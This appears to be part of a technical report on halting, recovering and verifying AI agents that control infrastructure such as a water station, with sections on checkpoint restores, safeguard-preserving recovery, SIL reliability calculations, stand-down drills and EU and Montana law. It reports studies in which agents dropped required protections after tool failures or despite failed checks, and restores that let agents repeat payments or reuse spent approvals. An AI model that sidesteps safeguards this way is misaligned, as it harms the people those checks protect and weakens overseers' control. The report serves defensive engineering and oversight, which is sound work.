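Idempotency keys work only if a repeated request carries the same key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) explains why this condition fails for language-model agents. In its main example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob and gives the transfer a new reference number. A confirmation service that Bob controls then sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent makes the payment again. The model generates a different reference number when it rewrites the request, so the bank treats the payment as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

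Khan found frameworks that repeat an action after an approval pause. The repeat is harder to detect here because the second request differs from the first. A key calculated from the request's text would not catch the repeat if the model changes the wording.

Zheng and colleagues used a simulated bank, the Claude Code coding tool and the Qwen3-32B model to test whether restoring an agent from a checkpoint could repeat a payment. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that the fault exists but is little guide to how often it occurs. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that an action takes effect exactly once.

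A restore can also revive an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment after the approval and directs it to delete another customer's data. In tests, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. The server refused every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

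ACRFence is their proposed remedy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log and ignores details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times. It then applies one of three rules:

- if the request means the same as a logged one, return the saved reply without acting again (replay);
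- if it differs in substance, such as a new recipient, block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work (fork);
- if it reuses a spent credential, warn the agent before it makes the call.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it. The station could avoid that risk because its commands have only a few fields. The gate can assign the keys itself, and ordinary code can check whether an hour's filling has already happened since the restored checkpoint. A restored agent that splits the same filling into three shorter runs is harder to catch, because the gate can detect this only by adding up the total volume.

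Later work addresses the checkpoint software. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) defines a machine-checked contract for pausing and resuming, measures five frameworks against it and provides a fix. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes newer tools, including one that saves an agent's memory and its software environment together. Saving both helps when the agent's work consists of files on one computer, but a checkpoint cannot restore physical conditions such as the amount of water in a tank.

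### Working around a failure without dropping the safeguards

If a tool fails partway through a task, an agent may attempt its own recovery by retrying the tool, choosing another or rewriting the plan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied whether agents abandon required protections when they do this. In one of their examples, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may find another upload tool and send the report unscanned. An attacker could cause this without instructing the agent, for instance by using up the scanner's quota.

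The first experiment tested seven models on 12 tasks. When the test disabled the protective service, agents dropped a protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when faults occurred at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so someone who checked only the result would have seen a success. Agents also skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs where every service worked, so much of the problem was unrelated to failures.

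Telling the agent about the failure did not reliably help. In a second experiment, agents went ahead without protection in 68 of 1,296 runs even though a verification tool had correctly reported to them that the check had failed.

Their remedy, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the effect it governs, whichever route the agent takes. It works in three parts:

1. It keeps a list of requirements and of trusted evidence that the agent has met them. The evidence belongs to one exact item, so a scan stops counting if the file changes.
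2. It tries a proposed detour on an isolated copy and rejects any plan that would act before meeting a requirement.
3. It checks the requirements again immediately before each action takes effect.

At the station, the requirement might be that two level readings agree before the pump starts. If the second gauge loses its connection, ARGUS would stop the agent from using a maintenance function that skips the comparison to start the pump. ARGUS could instead accept a technician's reading of the mechanical gauge in place of the missing one, which gives the same protection.

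Ma and colleagues then compared unguarded agents with guarded ones in 864 runs across four models. All 97 losses of protection happened in unguarded runs, with none in the 576 runs scheduled with the guard. They point out that a guard should achieve this if every action passes through it. The number of tasks the guarded agents could still finish is more informative.

| Model, with the protective service failing | Completed safely when the gate only refused | Completed safely when it also offered guidance |
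|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

The improvement for GPT-4o mini is statistically less certain than it appears in the table, and Qwen Plus gained less from guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly every task when the gate refused without giving guidance. Most of the benefit probably came from the guidance, since agents rarely used the option to test a whole plan in advance.

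Permission can also lapse during a recovery. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 cases, with no AI model choosing the steps, in which they changed or withdrew the agent's permission after it had made its plan. A version of ARGUS that relied on the original permission allowed all 112 final actions, while one that checked the current permission refused them all.

### AWS: a repair of under three hours and a restart of eleven

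An outdated check also caused the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The automation involved did not use AI. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault began in the system that publishes the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. On 19 October one copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy's check was out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan with its own older one. The other copy then deleted the older plan in a routine clean-up. This left the entry with no addresses,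 and the automation could not repair it.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main entry loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the problem to the address records |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes bring back key repair tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses by hand |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the overloaded server manager |
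| 5:28 a.m. | The manager has reconnected to all its servers |
| 10:36 a.m. | A backlog of network settings has cleared |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to lift the limits |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |

Repairing DynamoDB took 2 hours 37 minutes, but another 11 hours 25 minutes passed before AWS customers could start virtual servers normally. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy throughout. During the outage, the software that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registrations with them. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew all the registrations at once. This took so long that registrations expired before they were complete, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it.

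Such a queue can stop all progress. Suppose a control centre needs 10 seconds to reconnect a station, and a station that gets no answer within 60 seconds sends a new request. After a power cut, 50 stations call at once. The centre connects six in the first minute. The other 44 requests expire but stay in the queue, and 44 new ones join behind them. Working through the expired requests takes 440 seconds, by which time the new ones have expired too, so the centre never connects a seventh station. If the operator empties the queue and lets five stations call at a time, all 50 reconnect in 500 seconds.

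Automatic health checks also made recovery harder at AWS. They tested new equipment before it had received its network settings, marked it as faulty and took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned the automatic removal off at 9:36 a.m. and back on at 2:09 p.m.

AWS disabled the faulty address automation worldwide and said it would add protections before turning it on again. It also planned to test the server manager's recovery at large scale and to limit new work based on queue length. A utility with 50 stations should likewise rehearse restarting all of them at once, because a drill that restarts one station at a time would not reveal the overload.

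### What a compromise adds

The crew can usually trust last night's backup after an ordinary fault, but an intruder may have altered both the backup and the tools the crew would use to check it.

| Item | What an intruder may have done | A safer source |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Left a hidden program in every recent copy | An offline copy from before the intrusion |
| Agent's memory | Planted a false instruction or fact | An empty memory, with facts added after a check |
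| Credentials | Copied passwords and tokens | New ones issued from a clean machine |
| Safety system | Changed its thresholds or software | The maker's original software, then a physical test |

Backups are safe to restore only if they were made before the first intrusion. Suppose the utility keeps nightly backups for 14 days and discovers on 20 March that an intruder entered on 1 March. Its oldest backup dates from 6 March, so the intruder may have altered all of them. A monthly copy from before 1 March, stored offline, would give the crew a clean starting point, but they would have to re-enter any legitimate changes made since.

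An agent's memory needs separate treatment because it can carry instructions from one run to the next. An intruder might add the note "gauge 2 reads high, so ignore it", and reinstalling the model would not remove it. Wang and colleagues observe that a stored item can pass an integrity check even when its content is wrong. A person therefore has to check each important entry against the actual state of the plant.

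The crew should change credentials only after removing the intruder, who could otherwise read the new ones. Restoring the program that stores the credentials can also undo the change. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that single-use tokens reappeared when a user restored a copy of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. After any such restore, the crew should cancel the old tokens again.

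ASD's ACSC advises organisations to write and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. Its guidance covers office computing, so a utility must add its own checks for valves, gauges and safety trips.

### Triton: the safety system as the target

The last row of the table describes a real attack, which did not involve AI. On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex in Saudi Arabia. According to E&E News, the engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or the plant floor. Investigators then found malicious software, later named Triton, in the plant's Schneider Electric safety controllers. The FBI says Triton's purpose was to make safety systems stop working or operate unsafely. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* reports that another safety system detected the altered code and started the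 shutdown.

The plant had already shut down once that June. E&E News reports that the equipment's maker found little unusual, and the plant restarted. Investigators discovered the malware only after the second shutdown, so the plant probably ran for about two months with safety controllers it could not rely on.

Keeping a refinery shut until someone explains every trip would be very expensive, and most trips have benign causes such as a worn sensor. A reasonable middle course is to replace the controller that tripped with a spare, keep the original for examination, and block remote access to the safety system before restarting. This costs much less than a long closure and preserves the evidence if the cause turns out to be an attack.

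The safety system's own report is also poor evidence that it works, because malware can alter the report. The crew should test the physical result. At the station, a technician can lift the float switch by hand and confirm that the breaker opens and the pump stops. At a larger plant, engineers can apply a known test pressure to a sensor and check whether the valve moves.

### Returning authority in stages

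The station can return control quickly after a brief radio failure, under the conditions described earlier. After a dangerous command or a compromise, the agent should start again with almost no authority. ASD's ACSC recommends expanding an agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. Before the agent returns to service, engineers should run the repaired version on the recorded inputs from the incident in the isolated test system.

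| Stage | What the agent may do | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Read live data and record the commands it would have sent | Two weeks with no proposed command that the gate would refuse |
| Advising | Recommend actions, which an operator carries out | Thirty fillings, with every rejected recommendation explained |
| Limited control | Fill between 360 and 600 m³ while a technician is on site | Four weeks without a trip, plus a successful halt drill |
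| Full control | Work within the normal limits | Regular drills and reviews for as long as the agent runs |

The limits in the third stage give people time to react. At 600 m³, the tank has room for another 126 m³, so a fault that leaves the pump running would take 21 minutes to cause an overflow. At 360 m³, the town has two hours of water if the pump stops.

Each stage tests something that the previous one cannot. While the agent only observes, the PLC controls the pump, so the agent's decisions don't affect the level. Its commands may be sensible individually and still make the level swing up and down once it has control. In the advising stage, its decisions can affect the level, but the test depends on an attentive operator. The utility can check the operator's attention by including a few recommendations it knows to be wrong, with the gate set to block them, and seeing whether the operator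 rejects them.

Restoring the agent slowly often costs little, because the PLC keeps the town supplied in the meantime. If the agent normally saves £40 a day in electricity, ten weeks without it cost £2,800. Operators face more pressure to hurry at a plant that has given up its simpler controls and cannot run well without the agent.

A dangerous command at any stage should send the agent back to observing. A change of model should too, because the earlier tests covered a different system.

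## How reliable must these mechanisms be, and how are they tested?

While the agent gradually regains full control, the town depends on the float switch and the PLC to stop the pump if the agent makes another mistake. Either can fail unnoticed. A float can stick in its guide for months, and nobody will know until the water rises or a technician lifts it by hand.

Engineers describe this risk with the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function doesn't work when it is needed. The acceptable probability depends on how often the function is needed and how much harm a failure would cause. Suppose the agent would overfill the tank once every two years if nothing stopped it, and the utility accepts one flood per station every 1,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002.

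IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives the range for each level.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
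| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The station therefore needs SIL 2, with a probability of failure toward the low end of that range. The level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the breaker or valve, not to the agent. The table applies only when demands occur less than about once a year. If the agent made a dangerous mistake every week, engineers would have to use failures per hour instead.

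### One switch, two or three

Let λ be the rate at which a float switch develops hidden dangerous faults, and T the time between tests. The switch works just after a test. The chance that it has failed then rises steadily to about λT by the next test, so the average is about λT/2.

If the station has two switches and either can stop the pump, the function fails only when both have failed. The probability of this at time t after the test is (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval. A third option is to install three switches and stop the pump when any two detect high water. This design fails when two of the three switches have failed. There are three such pairs, so the average probability is 3 × λ²T²/3 = λ²T².

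Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive these formulas for identical, independent devices that technicians test at the same time. If each switch develops one hidden fault in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and a technician tests it yearly, the results are:

| Design | Formula | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | λT/2 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | λ²T²/3 | 0.00013 |
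| Two of three | λ²T² | 0.0004 |

A single switch misses the station's target of 0.002 by a factor of five. Both of the other designs seem to reach SIL 3.

### Failures with a common cause

Two floats in the same tank can both freeze in a frost, and a technician who misunderstands the instructions may refit both wrongly. Engineers account for such shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a device's failures that disable all the devices at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed equipment, and higher values where devices share their environment, design or maintenance.

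With a beta factor of 5 per cent, common causes add:

0.05 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.0005.

This term is larger than either result for independent failures. The total is about 0.0006 for two switches and 0.0009 for three. Adding a fourth or fifth switch would not reduce the common-cause part, but a different type of sensor might. For example, a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank is unlikely to freeze with the floats.

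The standard also raises the beta factor by half for a two-of-three design, according to the 61508 Association. That takes the total for three switches to about 0.0011, which is SIL 2.

If three good switches all trip one breaker, the breaker will probably account for most of the failure probability. In the association's worked example, three pressure sensors control a pair of valves, and the valves account for about 80 per cent of the failure probability. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777, above the station's target of 500. Correcting the beta factors lowers it to 717. The yearly valve test omits a leak check, so it finds only 85 per cent of hidden faults. Allowing for this and similar gaps in the other tests lowers the factor to 295, so the same hardware misses the target.

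These formulas describe faults that appear at random over time, such as corrosion. A wrong rule in the action gate is present from the first day, and a yearly test that never triggers the rule won't find it.

### Why three copies of one model are not three checks

Suppose three copies of a language model review the agent's commands, and the utility blocks any command that at least two of them object to. Each copy misses 1 per cent of dangerous commands. If their mistakes were independent, two or more copies would miss about 3 × 0.01² = 0.03 per cent of dangerous commands.

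However, copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this over 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. If the two copies fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95 per cent of the time. The vote at the station would then miss at least 0.95 per cent of dangerous commands, almost as many as a single copy would miss.

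The agents worked in sequence, so some errors may have passed from the first to the second. But the link between their errors weakened significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues used a different model for the second agent. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no clear further difference.

Using different models helps, though usually by less than multiplying their error rates suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, or share a developer or architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option.

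*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of a 1986 experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, using AI coding agents instead of human programmers. The 48 resulting programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and more programs written from the same specification would probably repeat them.

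A vote also needs a program to count it, and that program can fail. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three different models read chemical hazard codes from web pages. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual errors, but it was no clear improvement on the best model, which made none. The vote's only error came when one model's server was unavailable, leaving only two models to vote. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the counting program failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model. The study covered only nine chemicals, but it suggests that voting is useful when a designer can't tell in advance which model is weak.

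*R-BED* (2026) recommends assuming only what must be true when nobody has measured how often two checks miss the same dangerous commands. If each check misses 1 per cent of dangerous commands, the share that both miss may be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent. The utility should plan for 1 per cent unless it has evidence of a lower rate. A float switch is a more useful second check than another model because it shares no training data with the agent.

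### The cost of false trips

A safety function can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that frequent false trips make operators distrust the protection and sometimes bypass it. Each restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake. At the station, every false trip shuts the inlet and leaves four hours before the tank is empty.

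Suppose each switch gives 0.1 false signals a year and takes 0.01 years, or nearly four days, to repair. One switch then causes 0.1 false trips a year. If either of two can stop the pump, the rate doubles to 0.2. With a two-of-three vote, a false signal from one switch does nothing unless another switch also gives one during the repair:

(3 × 0.1) × (2 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0006 a year.

Common causes dominate here as well. If 5 per cent of false signals affect all three switches at once, they add 0.005 a year to the rate, about eight times as much as independent false signals do. The next table includes a 5 per cent common-cause share wherever it applies.

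| Design | Probability of failure on demand | False trips a year at one station | False trips a year at 50 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Either of two | 0.0006 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Two of three | 0.0009 | 0.0055 | 0.3 |

With two switches, a crew would have to investigate a false trip almost every month. The two-of-three design is slightly more likely to fail in an emergency, but it would avoid nearly all of those investigations, so it is probably the better choice for the utility.

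### What a clean test record proves

The formulas require a failure rate, which nobody has for new software, so the utility can only estimate one by running trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is roughly 3/n. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a failure rate below 1 per cent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

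| Clean trials | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 29 | Below 10% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

The last three rows match the upper limits of SIL 1, 2 and 3, although a SIL claim also requires evidence about how engineers design and maintain the system. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. The utility can discard that trial and restart the count only after fixing the cause, because it is then testing a new system.

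Even if all thirty fillings suggested earlier for the advising stage went well, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. An operator would also have reviewed each filling, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) warns that the failure rate under review can differ from the rate without it. The utility needs to know the rate without review before it lets the agent work alone.

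The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Pressing the halt button 300 times on one quiet afternoon is closer to one trial than to 300. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable runs but only nine chemicals, so they put the effective number of trials between 9 and 267, depending on how similar the repeated runs were. A record with no failures could support a failure rate below 28 per cent with 9 effective trials, or below 1.1 per cent with 267. An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the halt fails, however rare they are in ordinary use.

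Published figures often omit details needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a failure rate reported as 0 per cent, without the number of trials or the rounding used, doesn't even establish that there were no failures.

Testers also have to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for this. After each trial, testers calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. They stop when that limit falls below a value they chose at the start. This rule also assumes that test inputs come from the same mix as inputs in real use.

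### Breaking things on purpose

Waiting for rare faults would take years, so engineers cause them deliberately, which is called fault injection. They must write down the expected result before each test.

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent's heartbeats while the pump is running | The inlet is shut within 40 seconds |
| Freeze the level reading at 500 m³ | The station detects the mismatch with the second gauge and stops filling |
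| Crash the action gate | The PLC takes over, and no command from the agent reaches the pump |
| Hold back an "open valve" command until after a halt | The PLC discards it |
| Cut the radio link and freeze the level reading together | The inlet is shut within 40 seconds |

The last row combines two faults because safeguards that pass separate tests may depend on each other. *Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, AWS's guidance on running AI agents, describes recovery methods that work alone but fail in combination as a common mistake. It recommends quarterly fault-injection exercises away from live systems and a target recovery time for each type of failure.

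Engineers can test the PLC without flooding the yard by connecting it to a computer that simulates the tank, the pump and the valve. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, they can overfill the simulated tank hundreds of times a day and measure how fast the PLC responds. Sandia's trial of its voltage controller used the same approach. The simulated valve always closes in 20 seconds, but a real one may be stiff with rust, so the technician still has to time the real valve and lift the real float.

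A full restore test checks the backups. The crew rebuilds the control software on a blank computer from the offline copy and has it fill the simulated tank. They should use only the passwords and instructions that would survive a real loss. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies how long it would take to change every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

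### Ordering a team of agents to stop

An agent that stops promptly when working alone may not do so in a group. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should run a "stand-down drill" before they give agents any access to their systems. The drill checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. The article recommends running it with agents working as a team, and cites the Hugging Face attack.

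The drill should also be run under load. Suppose the radio gateway sends 10 messages a second. When the queue is empty, the halt order goes out in a tenth of a second. If agents at 50 stations have queued 600 commands and the halt order is placed behind them, it takes 60 seconds to go out, and a nearly full tank overflows. A test with one idle agent would not reveal this fault.

For a realistic drill, the utility could connect the agents to 50 simulated stations, let them create sub-agents and call tools in parallel, and order the halt at a random moment. One sub-agent should be a program written to ignore the order, so that the drill tests the gate and the PLC rather than the agents' compliance. The utility would then use four measures to describe the result.

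| Measure | Definition | Limit at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the operator's order until the last effect of any agent's command, with the pump stopped and the inlet shut | 40 seconds |
| Actions after halt | The number of agent actions that take effect after the order | None after the screen shows "halted" |
| Time to manual control | From the order until a person has operated the pump from its local switch and confirmed the flow | Three hours with a full tank |
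| Time to verified recovery | From the fault until someone has checked the restored system against the plant and returned it to normal operation | Set by the utility, since the PLC supplies the town meanwhile |

The clocks should stop on evidence from the plant, such as a flow meter reading, not on a message from the agent. The utility should report the slowest time and the number of drills, because an average can hide a dangerous result. If 19 drills take 5 seconds each and one takes 70, the average is about 8 seconds, even though the tank overflowed during the 70-second drill.

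How quickly staff can take manual control depends on whether they still have the skills, so they should not know the drill date in advance. Verified recovery can come long after the first repair, as it did in the 2025 AWS outage.

No organisation appears to have published results from a team stand-down drill at a power, water or transport site, and Homeland Security Newswire reports none. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, but participants played senior US officials choosing a response, so it tested policy decisions rather than an off switch. The nearest measurements come from Khan's software tests and from real incidents, such as the AI Security Institute's containment of its agents within an hour of an alert. A single incident can show that a halt was too slow, but not how often halts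 work.

### Tests and proofs

A test covers only the cases someone tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every case in a model of the system. Khan's proofs for SoundGate, for instance, apply to any number of runs and actions. A proof is especially useful for rare timing combinations, such as a cancellation that arrives at the same moment as an approval.

A proof depends on its assumptions, which can stop being true after installation. Suppose engineers prove that the station always shuts the inlet in time, assuming the valve closes in 20 seconds. Three years later, dirt has slowed the valve to 45 seconds. The watchdog needs 15 seconds and the PLC 5, so the response now takes 65 seconds and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no mathematical error.

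Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if analysts use the wrong model of how agents' failures overlap, collecting more data makes a statistical guarantee worse, because the estimate becomes more precise around the wrong value. Their own method makes no assumption about the overlap. Its guarantee is sound but weak, and for one chain of four agents it could certify a reliability of only 41 per cent.

A utility can test each assumption of a proof on site. If the proof depends on every command passing through the gate, a technician should try to reach the PLC by another route. If it depends on an accurate level reading, the technician should compare the gauge with the actual water level. The crew should repeat these checks after every change to the network, the valve or the software, since any such change can make an assumption false without triggering an alarm.

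## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

A utility that installs the watchdog, the halt counter and the manual switch described so far would mostly be doing so by choice. As of December 2026, few binding rules deal specifically with AI that controls infrastructure, and the most detailed ones, in the EU, do not apply yet. Technical standards bind a company only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to follow them, and government guidance is only advice. Several American bills would require an AI "kill switch", but none had become law by early December. Ordinary safety and water-supply rules cover the station whether or not it uses AI.

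### When the EU treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, and its infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system at a waterworks therefore falls under this entry only if it is intended as a safety component.

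Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are a water-pressure monitor and a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre.

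At the station, a model that detects high water and trips the pump would be a safety component under both the Article 3 definition and the recital. A demand forecast would not be one under either, as long as a bad forecast only raises the electricity bill. The agent that runs the pump is harder to classify. Its failure can flood the yard, which fits the definition, but it is part of the ordinary controls, which the recital seems to exclude. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a cautious utility would treat the agent as high-risk.

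These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts. The dates moved partly because the technical standards companies would use to demonstrate compliance were not ready. Most systems already in service by the deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline. A private utility that installs its agent in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties.

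### The EU duties on stopping, fail-safe plans and logs

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | At the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Let a person override the system, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | The button also stops the pump and shuts the inlet |
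| 15 | Provider | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do so | The PLC takes over |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically | The agent's readings, commands and refusals go into a log |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The supplier keeps its records of the model's calls |
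| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk | The utility keeps the gate's log and names the operators who may halt the agent |

A utility that connects a general-purpose chatbot to the pump has the duties of both provider and deployer if this new purpose makes the system high-risk.

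Article 14 comes close to this report's idea of a halt because it requires a safe state, not just a stopped program. It requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight measures, however, and does not define the safe state. It also sets no time limit, so the station's 60-second limit would have to come from the utility's own analysis. Under Article 15, robustness "may" be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans, so a provider could argue that it had met the duty in another way.

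Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification but not for infrastructure. A log of readings and commands might therefore comply without the full prompts that engineers need for re-execution. If the prompts must be kept too, six months of them at 1.4 GB a day would take up about 250 GB for each station. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

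### Montana considered a shutdown duty and removed it

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), introduced as Senate Bill 212, mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. The first version also required anyone who let AI control a critical infrastructure facility, even in part, to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The operator had to consider what a full shutdown would disrupt, have a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, review that plan every year, and test it.

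A later draft from the Montana Legislature kept the shutdown duty but limited it to "critical" AI systems. The final version dropped the duty, and the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) still requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and to consider a recognised framework such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section sets no deadline and requires no test, fallback or off switch. It also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, probably a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI. NIST's framework recommends having ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system that performs badly, so an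 operator who follows it closely would arrive at something like the deleted duty, but the law only requires the operator to consider the framework.

The duty is also narrow. In the version the Montana Legislature passed, an AI system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act does not define "consequential decision." The exceptions include narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, much like those in the EU's act, and tools that give users information or recommendations in natural language under an acceptable-use policy. The law would probably cover the agent that runs the pump, if starting a pump counts as consequential, but probably not an AI that only advises the station's operator.

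The act allows the government to restrict computing only for a compelling interest, and the legislators also changed the examples of such an interest, though this change has had less attention. The first version listed the ability to shut down AI and return infrastructure to human control. The enacted version replaced this with the development of a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so a state agency could still defend a shutdown rule, but with less support from the text.

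Some accounts still describe the earlier version as the law. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* describes Montana's law as requiring a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text contains no such requirement. The same article lists similar bills moving in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina in 2026.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, in the version that a House committee reported, does not restore the duty, but it requires a risk management policy that conforms to a recognised framework. Montana requires operators only to consider such a framework. Ohio operators would need to have the policy in place within a "reasonable period" after deployment. The bill also repeats the reference to "ISO/IEC 4200". ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model text for other legislatures, places no duty on infrastructure operators and mentions risk policies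 only as an example of a compelling interest. A similar measure in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US*.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

Engineers who want to put AI inside a safety function have little to certify it against. IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels (SILs), predates modern AI. Its 2010 edition mentions AI only for correcting faults, and marks that use "not recommended" at SIL 2, the level the station needs, and above.

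In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems. Technical reports set no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to this one. It classifies AI systems by how the AI is used and how well engineers can assure its safety.

On the first question, it separates AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI isolated enough to have no effect on it. The station's agent belongs to the third group because it is not part of the float switch, but each of its mistakes places a demand on the switch. If the agent makes a mistake every month instead of every two years, the switch has to prevent 24 times as many floods.

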